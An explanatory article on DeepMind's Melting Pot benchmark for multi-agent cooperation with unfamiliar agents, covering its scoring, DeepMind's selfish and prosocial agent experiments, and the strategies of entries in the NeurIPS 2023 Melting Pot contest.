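# Melting Pot: DeepMind's test of cooperation with unfamiliar agents, and the NeurIPS 2023 contest

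## What Melting Pot tests and how it scores agents

Melting Pot is a collection of simulated multi-player games that researchers use to test whether artificial agents that learned together can also do well among agents they have never met. The AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, released it in July 2021 and a much larger second version in 2022. The name refers to places where many immigrants settle and their cultures mix, because the test mixes two populations of agents in one game.

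The agents learn through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents train at once in a shared environment. Without being told the rules, each agent tries actions and gradually shifts toward those that brought reward. Researchers often train a group through self-play, in which the agents meet only one another. Programs trained largely in this way have beaten professional players at the board game Go and the video game StarCraft II.

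Many of Melting Pot's games are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. A good number of these are social dilemmas, in which each player can gain by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which announced the first version, uses road traffic as an example. Every car has an incentive to get its own passenger home as fast as possible, but when all of them act on it, the result can be a traffic jam.

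*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, an earlier DeepMind paper by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), gives an exact definition of a social dilemma for any number of players. In a game with N players, let C(k) be what a player earns by cooperating when k of the others cooperate, and D(k) what it earns by defecting. For the game to be a social dilemma, a player must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, C(N−1) > D(0), and more than it would as the only cooperator, C(N−1) > C(0). Defecting must also earn a player more than cooperating when few of the others cooperate (Hughes and colleagues call this "fear"), when many of them do ("greed"), or in both cases.

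### Why the test needs strangers

Agents that train only with one another can overfit to one another. In *Pure Coordination in the Matrix*, one of Melting Pot's games, eight players collect tokens in three colours and earn reward when they meet someone who has collected the same colour. All three colours work equally well, so one group may learn to collect red and another blue, and each will do very well by itself. If members of both groups play together, their scores drop, even though each agent is as skilled as before.

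*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured how much reward agents lose with unfamiliar partners. The researchers trained pairs of agents in separate runs under identical conditions, then swapped partners between runs. On one small map, where agents could see nearly everything, they lost an average of 34.2% of their reward after the swap. In two other games they lost nothing, presumably because those games didn't require coordination. More recent results are also mixed. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites agents whose win rate fell from 100% with familiar partners to 0% with new ones, but in its own experiment, agents trained with a standard method in which each learns independently played well with new teammates. The loss therefore depends on the game and the training method, and it can't be determined from training scores.

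Other parts of machine learning have a routine answer to this sort of problem. Researchers training a program to recognise images keep some images back and test the program on those. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) wanted to do the same for multi-agent learning, but the obstacle was the work needed to create new tests. People can label a set of test images with fairly little effort, whereas building a single new test environment for a reinforcement learner takes about as much work as designing a new computer game.

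DeepMind gets around this obstacle by using trained agents as the test items. One agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, so a player who has learned to beat a fixed set of opponents faces a new problem when the opponents change, even if the map and rules stay the same. DeepMind trains a set of agents, keeps them out of the training of the agents being tested, and uses them only in the test. It can then make many tests from one map by training more agents.

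Leibo and colleagues explain what a good group of agents should be able to do with the case of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company has to build a whole fleet of separate decision-makers, and it does not know what traffic they will meet. Its cars may be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' vehicles. They may sell so well that they become the majority. The proportion may even change from one day to the next, say because a competitor recalls its cars. Leibo and colleagues draw three requirements from the case:

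1. The agents must perform well across a range of situations in which individuals depend on one another.
2. They must deal effectively with unfamiliar individuals, who may be human.
3. They must give a satisfactory answer to the question "what if everyone behaved like that?"

The last of these, universalization, has since become less prominent. Google DeepMind's current page for the software lists only the first two.

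### From substrate to scenario

Each Melting Pot test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is a game's map, objects and rules, without its players. The background population is a set of ready-made agents called bots. The agents under test are called the focal population, and they meet the bots only at test time. Each scenario fixes the number of players from each population.

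Formally, a substrate is a partially observable general-sum Markov game. "Partially observable" means that each player sees only part of the map, normally an 11-by-11-square window that reaches nine rows ahead and one row behind. "General-sum" means that one player's gain need not be another's loss. In a "Markov game", the current state and all the players' actions determine the probability of each possible next state. The focal agents receive their view as coloured pixels and have to learn the rules by playing.

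In the first stage, researchers train their agents on the bare substrate for as long as they like and with any method, but they may not train them on the scenarios. They may let an agent see the other players' rewards and observations during training, as many methods do, although agents that come to rely on this information will do badly in the second stage, when it is gone. In the second stage, the agents play the scenarios without further training. They already know the map and rules, so only the other players are new to them.

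The test fills each focal place in a scenario by drawing one agent at random from the trained population. The draws are independent, so the same agent can fill two places and another can be left out. Suppose seven agents trained together on a game in which somebody has to do the chores, and one learned to do them all while the other six learned to rely on it. The group does very well in training, but if a scenario calls for four focal agents, there is a (6/7)⁴, or about 54%, chance that none of them is the worker. Leibo and colleagues deliberately designed the test to penalise such fixed roles. A division of labour can still succeed if the agents work it out during the game, each taking up whatever job the others are neglecting.

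In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the bots, and scenarios usually test whether the cooperation the agents developed among themselves survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents often have to recognize and adopt the bots' conventions. Some scenarios, such as the team games, have equal numbers of each.

The first version also had a universalization mode, which uses no bots. The test draws one focal agent and fills every place in the game with copies of it. A group of one worker and six idlers scores poorly whichever agent is copied, since seven idlers produce nothing and seven workers leave nobody to collect the rewards. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that this mode does not strictly test generalization, because researchers could easily use the same setup in training, but they kept it to diagnose failures.

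### How the designers make the bots

The bots have to behave in a recognisable way, even among focal agents that are also unfamiliar to them. Leibo and colleagues build them in three steps.

The designers first decide what a bot should do, then find a reward that will produce that behavior. The game software records events, such as one player zapping another with a beam or eating an apple, and the designers can attach reward to any of them. This makes learning much easier for the bot than for the focal agent, which has only pixels and the game's own reward. The designers can also use penalties. For *Commons Harvest*, a game about over-picking apples, they wanted pacifist bots, so they took reward away each time a bot used its zapping beam.

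Next, the designers train the bots. A bot that has practised only with other specialists might fail when it meets an ordinary player, so some bots train alongside agents that pursue the game's normal reward and therefore probably resemble the future focal agents. In a rock-paper-scissors game, for instance, the bots that always play rock, paper or scissors trained with "free" bots that could play any strategy.

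Finally, the designers check each candidate by having it play 10 to 30 episodes with a fixed set of other bots, some familiar to it and some not. They discard any candidate that does not behave as trained.

When a behaviour is too complicated for a single reward, the designers use a method they call a "puppet". They train one neural network to pursue several simple goals, such as cleaning or eating, by switching the goal at random intervals and rewarding the network for following the current one. A short hand-written program then chooses the goal, with rules of the form "if this event happens, run that behaviour". They used this method to make a bot that cleans only if other players are cleaning, a behaviour that would be hard to reward directly but can be written as a rule in a line or two of code.

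### The score, worked through in Clean Up

Melting Pot's main score is the focal per-capita return, the average reward of the focal agents with the bots' rewards left out:

$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here N is the number of players in the game, and m is the number of focal players. R_i is player i's total reward over an episode, and 𝔼 is the expected value over the random draw of focal agents and bots. c_i is 1 if player i is focal and 0 if it is a bot, so the sum includes only focal players' rewards. The 2023 contest ranked its entries on a rescaled version of the same quantity, as *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes.

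*Clean Up*, a game that Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018, shows what this formula rewards. Seven players share an orchard and a river, and each apple a player collects is worth one point. The river fills with pollution at a constant rate. As pollution rises, the apples grow more slowly, and above a certain level they stop growing. A player can clean only a little of the river at a time, directly in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to clean. Cleaning earns no points. Players can also zap one another, which removes the victim for 50 time steps.

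Each player therefore has an incentive to stay among the apples while someone else cleans the river, but if all seven do that, the apples soon run out. Hughes and colleagues checked whether a five-player version met their definition of a social dilemma by taking the cleaning tool away from some agents and comparing the rewards of cleaners and free riders. The payoffs met the conditions.

In another scenario, three focal agents visit four altruistic bots. The bots spend most of their time cleaning, rarely eat, and behave the same way whatever the visitors do. The first two rows of the table show this scenario, and the last two show one with free-riding bots. The numbers in all four rows are invented for illustration.

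| Scenario and behaviour of the focal agents | Apples, focal agents | Apples, bots | Focal per-capita return | Bots' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three visit four altruists; all three only eat | 100, 90, 80 | 5 each | 90 | 5 |
| Three visit four altruists; one cleans half the time | 105, 95, 40 | 5 each | 80 | 5 |
| Four host three free riders; nobody cleans | 0 each | 0 each | 0 | 0 |
| Four host three free riders; all four clean, then eat | 20 each | 40 each | 20 | 40 |

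In the first row, the score is (100 + 90 + 80) / 3 = 90. In the second, one visitor helps clean the river, and the score falls to 80. The river was already clean enough, so the cleaning adds no apples, and the other visitors pick up only some of the apples the cleaner leaves, which makes never cleaning the best policy in this scenario.

That may look like a strange thing for a test of cooperation to reward. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the report on the second version, defends it on the grounds that these bots hardly eat, so apples the visitors leave would mostly go to waste. On that reasoning, eating is also best for the group, and in the table the seven players together collect 290 apples in the first case and 260 in the second. The defence is sound, but it depends on how these particular bots behave, and a focal agent that has never cleaned a river will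 get full marks without having learned anything about the bots.

The same agent fails when the positions are reversed. In the other scenario, four focal agents host three bots that eat but never clean. If the focal agents do not clean either, no apples grow and the score is 0. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four should clean at the same time, so that apples appear faster than the three free riders can eat them and some are left when the cleaners return to the orchard. In the invented figures, the free riders collect twice as much as the agents that cleaned, but the focal agents still score 20 instead of 0. The formula does not count what the bots eat, so neither envy nor fairness affects the result.

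So under this formula, free riding scores better in one scenario and hard work scores better in the other. An agent with one fixed habit will do well in some of the tests and badly in others. A fixed habit is an even greater disadvantage in further scenarios. In some of them, the bots alternate between all cleaning and all eating, and the focal agents do best to clean while the bots eat. Another has a single bot that helps only when it sees at least two other players at the river.

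### What the score leaves out

Agapiou and colleagues give two reasons for choosing this score. They wanted a measure that is easy to interpret and lets researchers compare training methods directly. They also wanted one that works in every game in the collection. Adding up the rewards of all the players, including the bots, would not work in the zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the others lose, so the total is always zero however well anyone plays.

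A drawback is that the score is the same however a given total is divided among the focal agents. Agapiou and colleagues concede this in their notes on a version of *Commons Harvest* where a single player can occupy a room full of apples and keep everyone else out. Focal agents could in principle take turns in the rooms and collect just as many apples in total. The designers had never seen agents learn to do that, and doing so would not raise their score.

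The designers proposed two secondary measures for judging whether agents are fit for practical use. The first is the background per-capita return, which is the bots' average reward. It gives a rough idea of how the focal agents might affect people around them, since agents can raise their own score in ways that harm everyone else. The second is the equality of the bots' rewards, calculated as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 when all the bots get the same reward and is close to 0 when one bot out of many gets all the reward. Leibo and colleagues reported both measures only for scenarios in which at least half of the players were bots, so that there were enough bots to average over, and they excluded zero-sum games.

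Neither measure compares the two sides. In the scenario with the altruists, each bot has 5 apples while the visitors average 90. The equality measure is still a perfect 1, because it covers only the bots, and they all have the same amount. The background return is 5 whether or not a visitor helps with the cleaning. To measure the gap between visitors and bots, a researcher would have to compare the two averages.

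### Version 2.0

The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for two to sixteen players. The second, released in 2022, has over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Most have mixed incentives, but some are games of pure competition or pure common interest.

The main technical novelty in version 2.0 is the player role. The first version fully supported only games in which all players have the same kinds of observation and the same possible actions. In version 2.0, a player's observations, possible actions and preferences can all depend on its role. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, a game in which berries ripen faster the more of the map is planted with one colour, the standard line-up has eight players who prefer red berries and eight who prefer green. Researchers can train agents for every role a game allows, but in a scenario the agents face both unfamiliar bots and a mixture of roles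 that the researchers did not know beforehand.

In version 2.0.0, DeepMind also replaced all the earlier substrates, bots and scenarios with new versions, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*. *Clean Up* kept its rules, but its turn-taking bots now change jobs every 200 steps instead of every 250, and its most easily persuaded reciprocator waits for two other cleaners instead of one. Scores from 2021 and 2022 therefore come from different tests, even when the game has the same name.

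## DeepMind's experiments: selfish and prosocial agents among strangers

DeepMind tested its own agents on both versions of Melting Pot, in 2021 and 2022. Each time it compared selfish agents, which learned from their own reward, with prosocial agents, which learned from the group's average reward. The selfish agents scored higher on average in both experiments, but the results varied widely between games, and in at least one game the result reversed from 2021 to 2022.

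### The 2021 experiment

Leibo and colleagues used three learning algorithms. A3C was a well-established, general-purpose method. V-MPO was newer and had the best results on many single-agent tests. OPRE was a method for games with several players. An OPRE agent switches among 16 broad strategies and, during training only, can use what the other players see.

For each algorithm, the researchers trained one group of agents on each of the 21 substrates, with one agent per player. Each agent trained for a billion steps. The researchers then trained prosocial versions by having the players share their rewards, except in zero-sum games, where the group's average reward is always zero.

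V-MPO did best on average across the roughly 85 scenarios, followed by OPRE and A3C. The three did about equally well in mixed-motive games, but V-MPO did much better than the other two in competitive ones such as *King of the Hill*, in which two teams fight over the centre of the map.

The table gives the focal per-capita return of A3C and OPRE agents in three games.

| Game and partners | Selfish A3C | Prosocial A3C | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial OPRE |
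|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stag Hunt*, self-play | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| *Stag Hunt*, one visitor among seven hare hunters | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| *Stag Hunt*, one visitor among seven stag hunters | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| *Prisoner's Dilemma*, self-play | 7.1 | 20.0 | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| *Prisoner's Dilemma*, one visitor among seven cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 | 28.2 | 5.5 |
| *Clean Up*, self-play | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 72.8 |
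| *Clean Up*, four hosts and three free riders | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 |

In *Stag Hunt*, players collect tokens for stag or hare and then meet in pairs. Hunting stag earns 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 if the partner hunts hare, while hunting hare always earns 2. Prosocial OPRE agents earned 41.6 points each when they played among themselves. When one of them joined seven hare hunters, it earned 2.4, barely more than the 1.3 earned by an agent acting at random. The selfish OPRE agent earned 26.4 alongside the same hare hunters.

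*Bach or Stravinsky* is a game in which two players earn reward only if they pick the same composer, though they prefer different ones. Selfish and prosocial OPRE agents earned almost the same reward in self-play (10.4 and 10.6), but among bots that always picked Bach, the selfish agents earned 8.9 and the prosocial ones 1.6.

Leibo and colleagues attribute these failures to overfitting. They argue that prosocial agents learn only cooperative strategies in self-play, so defectors can exploit them at test time. This is plausible for the hare hunters, but it doesn't explain why prosocial agents also did worse among bots that hunted stag, and a bot that always picks Bach isn't really defecting. Another problem that Leibo and colleagues mention may explain these cases better. When players share their rewards, an agent has trouble working out which rewards its own actions produced, and it may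 become a "lazy agent" that relies on the others' work. Such an agent would earn little whoever it played with. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In *Prisoner's Dilemma*, prosocial groups earned about three times as much as selfish groups in self-play, but an agent placed with seven unconditional cooperators scores highest by defecting on them. Some of the selfish agents' overall lead therefore comes from DeepMind's choice of bots.

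The result was the opposite in *Clean Up*, the game with the polluted river. All three selfish groups ended up with no apples in self-play, and only the prosocial agents learned to do clearly better than random play. The best prosocial group, trained with V-MPO, collected 188.6 apples each. In the open version of *Commons Harvest*, where a patch of apples never grows back once players have stripped it, selfish groups picked about 16 apples each in self-play, compared with 30 for random agents and between 51 and 66 for prosocial groups. Random agents presumably pick too slowly to strip the patches.

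*Collaborative Cooking*, in which players prepare dishes together, defeated every algorithm. None scored above zero in self-play.

The universalization test, which fills a game with copies of one agent, revealed a different weakness in *Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles*. Players in this game make food by keeping two cycles of chemical reactions running. OPRE agents earned 237.9 each in self-play and between 139 and 178 in the scenarios with bots, but copies of a single agent earned 1.5. The agents had each specialized in part of the work and relied on others to do the rest, which the scenarios with bots had not revealed.

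Selfish agents compare less well when the bots' rewards are also counted. In an appendix, Leibo and colleagues report that bots earned more on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones, except in the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task and so were poor partners. Prosocial agents usually did not make the bots' rewards less equal. In *Chicken*, where a player gains by being aggressive towards a partner who gives way, they raised the bots' rewards a great deal but made them slightly less equal, probably because not every bot could find a prosocial player to exploit.

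All of these results come from one training run per algorithm and game, so any single score could be luck. Leibo and colleagues also took each algorithm's settings from its original publication and did not tune them.

### The 2022 rerun

For version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues trained new ACB and OPRE agents, with three runs per substrate, but left out V-MPO. ACB, short for Actor-Critic Baseline, was their new name for A3C, because their program had become very different from the original A3C. ACB scored higher than OPRE on average, whereas in 2021 OPRE had beaten A3C.

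They first suggest that the new order may be due to PopArt, a technique that keeps the size of a game's rewards from disrupting learning. In 2021 only V-MPO had it. In 2022 they added it to ACB and OPRE, and they suspect that ACB benefited more.

These agents learn partly by predicting their future reward and then correcting the prediction. If rewards in one game are a thousand times as large as in another, the corrections are also about a thousand times as large, and a learning rate that suits one game can wreck learning in the other. Some earlier agents dealt with this by clipping large rewards. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced PopArt as a replacement for clipping, and *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) adapted it to the family of algorithms that includes A3C.

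With PopArt, the network predicts a normalised value n(s) for each situation s, and the program converts it into an ordinary reward prediction:

$$v(s) = \sigma\, n(s) + \mu$$

Here μ is a running average of the rewards the network is trying to predict, and σ measures their spread. The agent learns in normalised units, so its corrections stay about the same size in every game. But μ and σ change as the agent improves, and each change would distort the predictions the network has already learned to make. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the network outputs 2, which makes the prediction 20. If μ rises to 50 and σ to 25, the same output would give a prediction of 100. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time, so that the output becomes −1.2 and the prediction is still 20.

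Experiments in other papers confirm that PopArt can make a large difference. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared a close relative of A3C with and without PopArt in a simple game called *Catch*. At the normal reward scale, both versions scored close to 1, with the plain one slightly ahead. With all rewards multiplied by 1,000, the plain version fell to 0.002, while the PopArt version scored 0.996. With rewards divided by 1,000, both failed. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found that V-MPO agents playing *Capture the Flag* consistently earned more with PopArt than without it, averaged over 25 runs.

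Melting Pot's rewards vary widely. In 2021, V-MPO had its most striking lead in *King of the Hill*, where a team can win or lose almost 1,000 points in an episode. That would make sense if PopArt mattered, but V-MPO may simply have been the better algorithm for that game. Agapiou and colleagues also changed the hardware and the learning settings, and they added scenarios that may have been harder for OPRE. Their version of OPRE averaged its information about the other players, which probably hurt it in large games. PopArt is therefore a reasonable guess at the cause, but testing it would require a run in which only PopArt changed.

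Selfish agents again led on average. Prosocial agents did best in *Clean Up*, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two versions of *Commons Harvest* and, surprisingly, *Stag Hunt*, which a year earlier had been one of the main examples of prosocial agents failing.

Nobody has established why the *Stag Hunt* result reversed. The test scenarios changed between 2021 and 2022, although the payoffs stayed the same. In 2021, the focal agents were the minority in all three scenarios with bots. The 2022 version of the eight-player game has eight scenarios, including two in which the focal agents are the majority, and a new two-player version adds ten more. Focal agents in the majority mostly meet one another, as they do in self-play, where prosocial OPRE agents had already outscored selfish ones in 2021. The new training setup could also have helped the prosocial agents, or the 2021 result, which came from a single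 run, could have been due to chance. Running the 2022 agents on the 2021 scenarios would help separate these explanations.

In *Collaborative Cooking*, *Capture the Flag* and the rock-paper-scissors games, the agents scored close to the level of random play. The cooking scores were low partly because Agapiou and colleagues left out the extra training rewards that most other researchers use to guide agents through the recipe. They did this so that they could treat all games alike.

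Agapiou and colleagues warn against judging any algorithm by these results. They had not tuned the algorithms carefully or tried to maximize scores, and they encouraged other researchers to run their own baselines. Entrants in the 2023 contest later beat baselines of this kind. The warning also applies to the comparison of selfish and prosocial agents. Sharing rewards changes an agent's goal but also makes learning harder, so a low prosocial score doesn't show that concern for the group is a bad policy among strangers. Both reports conclude that a successful agent must balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

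### How the 0-to-1 scores can mislead

A score of 30 may be excellent in one game and terrible in another. To average across games, DeepMind converted the focal per-capita return R in each scenario to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

The worst and best returns come from all the agents in the comparison, including a random agent and an exploiter. The random agent ignores what it sees and is meant to mark the bottom. The exploiter trains directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps and is meant to mark the top. Among the hare hunters in *Stag Hunt*, for example, the random agent earned 1.3 and the exploiter 54.4, so the selfish A3C agent's 28.6 becomes 0.51 and the prosocial agent's 6.6 becomes 0.10.

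This works well when random play is bad and the exploiter is good. But in one 2021 cooking scenario, where a single visitor joined three bots that could cook without help, the random agent earned 247.8, almost as much as the exploiter's 268.0. The worst agent, selfish V-MPO, earned 161.5, so the formula would give an agent that acts at random a score of 0.81. In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues also found that the random agent beat every trained agent in some cooking scenarios because it stayed out of the skilled bots' way.

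The opposite problem occurs in *Coins*, a two-player game in which random play scores very badly. Each player has a colour and earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. In one scenario, the bot takes only its own coins until the focal agent takes a coin of the bot's colour, and then it takes coins of both colours for a while. In the invented example below, 100 coins appear, 50 in each colour, and the players pick up all of them.

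| Focal agent | Coins it takes | Coins of its colour the bot takes | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 10 | 45 | 10 − 90 = −80 | 0 |
| Grabs every coin it can | 50 | 25 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 0.62 |
| Takes only its own colour | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

The agent in the second row never cooperates and ends with nothing, yet it scores 0.62 because the random agent did so badly. If no agent in the comparison had learned to cooperate, the second agent would be the best and score 1. In 2022, DeepMind's agents got some of their highest scores in *Coins*, but those scores are poor evidence that the agents cooperated.

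An exploiter's score can also be too low to serve as the top of the scale. Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent. Five were in a rock-paper-scissors game, for which the researchers trained a stronger replacement. Leibo and colleagues had already given two reasons for such failures. Some bots are too strong for a beginner to learn anything from playing them, whereas agents in self-play start with opponents as weak as themselves. Other scenarios require cooperation, but exploiters learn only from their own reward.

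Cooperation was missing in *Clean Up* with three free riders. The exploiters collected no apples in this scenario in 2021, so the prosocial V-MPO group did best, with 28.4 apples each. The formula gives this group a perfect score of 1, although four agents that cleaned and harvested well might have collected far more.

Rescaling never changes the order of the agents within a scenario, so the comparisons in *Stag Hunt* and *Clean Up* hold regardless of how the exploiters performed. The overall rankings are less reliable, because a 20-point gap between two agents counts for more in scenarios where the best and worst returns are closer together. A better exploiter or a worse random agent can therefore change an algorithm's average even if its agents play the same way.

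## The 2023 contest: rules, rankings and what the winning agents did

DeepMind had not tried to get the highest possible scores from its own agents. In 2023, an open Melting Pot contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave other people the chance to try. The Cooperative AI Foundation, an English charity, ran the contest with researchers from MIT and Google DeepMind, and the foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored it. The foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* lists $10,000 in prizes, and up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants to support people from underrepresented groups.

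Each team had to submit a population of agents for each of four games. One was *Clean Up*, the game with the polluted river. The other three were:

- *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*: eight players collect green tokens for cooperating or red ones for defecting, then meet in pairs. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator gets nothing.
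- *Allelopathic Harvest*: the berry-planting game, in which sixteen players gain by settling on one of three colours but do not all prefer the same one.
- *Territory: Rooms*: nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards at random from the walls they have claimed, by touch or with a beam. They can also destroy walls, and they can zap one another out of the game for good.

### The definition and the score

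The organisers wanted to reward "cooperative intelligence". Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, define this as how well an agent can achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across a wide range of environments and partners. By social welfare they mean the total reward of all the players, bots included. They then measure cooperative intelligence with this formula:

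$$CI(F) = \int \bar{R}_{\text{focal}}\big(F(M)\mid S\big)\, dP(S)$$

F is a training method, and F(M) is the population it produces for the substrate M. S is a scenario, and P gives each scenario its weight. The quantity inside the integral is the focal per-capita return, so cooperative intelligence is the average focal return over a chosen set of scenarios.

The definition includes social welfare, but the scoring formula does not. Welfare affects scores only through the choice of scenarios, because the organisers kept to those in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting welfare. Even in these scenarios, an agent that does something else may score highest. One of the contest's *Prisoner's Dilemma* scenarios places focal agents among bots that always cooperate. Defecting against such a bot raises a focal agent's score, because it earns 5 instead of 3, but lowers welfare, because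 the pair earns 5 in total instead of 6.

To maximize the score in this game, two focal agents should cooperate when they meet, because both of their rewards count. When a focal agent meets a bot, only the agent's own reward counts, and defecting earns a higher reward unless the bot retaliates later. Some bots did retaliate. They cooperated until other players had defected on them a set number of times, then defected in every later interaction. A team could therefore raise its score considerably if its agents could tell one another from bots.

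### Three phases

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalization | 12 held out, scores shown | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | all 51 held out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Over 600 people in more than 100 teams took part, but fewer than a quarter of the teams reached the final. In the first two phases, each team could submit two entries a day. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier entries, and the organisers ranked it by the best one.

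These rules were looser than Melting Pot's original protocol, under which Agapiou and colleagues count any training on the test scenarios as cheating. In the contest, teams had the code for the 22 public scenarios and details of the bots in them, and could use both freely. The 51 final scenarios were new but came from the same distribution, varying features such as the number of focal players or the mix of reciprocating and convention-following bots. Teams had also received feedback from twelve of them in the practice phase. So the final mostly tested whether agents could handle new variants of the kinds of bots their designers had already studied.

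### What a score of 1.0 means

AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, told entrants that the worst baseline from the Melting Pot 2.0 report would get 0 in each scenario and the best would get 1. Scenario scores were averaged within each game, and the final score was the average over the four games. Tešić and colleagues, who later reanalysed the entries, read the scale in the same way. Trivedi and colleagues also describe it this way in one passage, but in another they say the ends of the scale come from a random agent and an exploiter. The two descriptions agree if the random agent and the exploiter were among the baselines, as they had been when DeepMind rescaled its own results.

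So a score of 1.0 in a scenario means that a team matched the best baseline there. A team could score far higher where all the baselines had done badly, and this can lift its overall score. For example, a hypothetical team that scores 2.2, 1.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the four games averages 1.05 and counts as better than the best baseline, although it did worse in two of the games. Still, no baseline can score more than 1 in any scenario, so a team that averages more than 1 has beaten every baseline on this scale.

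### Who won

Eight of the 23 finalists averaged more than 1.0. Trivedi and colleagues identify the teams in their rankings by number, not name, but their description of the first-place entry, a set of hand-written rules, matches the entry by a team called Marlshmallows. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024), written by the members of team rookie from Xiamen University, reports that their team came second. Third place is less certain. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes Tess-v1 after these two, then monkey_king and MeltingTeam, but it may not list the teams in order of rank.

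The prizes were $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. Under AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules*, winners had to release their code under an open licence to collect the money. The rules also let teams design their agents however they preferred, so an agent that used no learning was able to win a contest meant to advance multi-agent reinforcement learning.

### The hand-written entries

Marlshmallows wrote a separate program for each game. The most elaborate was for *Territory: Rooms*, where its agents had to work out which of their neighbours were on their side. The contest didn't allow agents to send messages, so each agent signalled by starting with a fixed routine of turning and firing its claiming beam. It treated any neighbour that did not perform the routine as a bot.

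At the start, an agent could typically see only four of the eight other players, so the team added a greeting for later meetings. When two players first came into view of each other, each had to fire its claiming beam. Bots also fire that beam during normal play, so one might fire at the right moment by accident. But a focal agent needs at most eight greetings, one for each other player, so the agents classified any player that fired more than eight times as a bot.

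The agents used this knowledge to attack. They took walls that were unclaimed or belonged to bots, and from step 70 they broke through walls to reach more targets. They searched for the shortest path to each target, stayed out of the bots' firing range, and exploited the delay between a bot's shots.

In *Clean Up*, Marlshmallows' agents first lined up along the west wall. At step 35 the two closest to the water became cleaners, and the others at the wall only harvested apples from then on. A cleaner left the river if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it had recently seen enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). It returned when the apples ran out. Melting Pot draws agents from a population at random, which puts populations with fixed roles at a disadvantage. Marlshmallows avoided this problem by assigning roles after the game had started.

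Its rules for the other two games were cruder. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, the agents ate ripe berries, turned other berries red when there were none to eat, and zapped any green player that came within range. In *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they collected red tokens whenever they saw any and then interacted with the nearest player. They had no signal for recognizing each other, so if two of them met with red tokens, each would earn 1 instead of the 3 they would have earned by cooperating.

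The team monkey_king also wrote rules by hand, after working out how to identify each object from the colour values at certain positions in the image. Its *Clean Up* agents lined up too, counted their teammates at step 30, and shared out the work by number. With three focal agents, for example, one cleaned and two ate. Its *Prisoner's Dilemma* agents were more forgiving than the winner's. They looked for cooperation and switched to defecting only after others had defected repeatedly. In *Territory*, its agents first claimed only their own rooms, then guarded them and retaliated against intruders, and from step 200 invaded rooms whose walls were mostly unclaimed.

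Trivedi and colleagues think hand-written rules did so well because the games are easy for a person to understand. A developer could watch the agents play, find a weakness and fix it the same day. They suggest that trained agents might have had the advantage in a game with more obscure rules.

### The entries that learned

Team rookie trained its agents with value decomposition, a method for working out how much each member of a group contributed to a shared reward. Each agent i estimates the value Q_i of an action u_i, given its history τ_i of observations and actions. Training adjusts the agents' networks so that the sum of these estimates predicts the reward of the whole group:

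$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\tau,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(\tau_i,u_i)$$

Suppose one agent values cleaning at 6 and eating at 4, and another values cleaning at 2 and eating at 5. The sum is largest, at 11, when the first cleans and the second eats, which is what happens if each picks its own best action. The agents need to train together, but they can play without central control.

To make learning easier, the team labelled objects in 1,000 game images by hand and trained a separate network to recognise them. It also added simple bots to the training games. In *Clean Up*, four learning agents trained with one selfish bot, and the team penalised agents for standing around in open space, in an empty orchard or in a clean river. Qin and colleagues report leading the rankings in this game.

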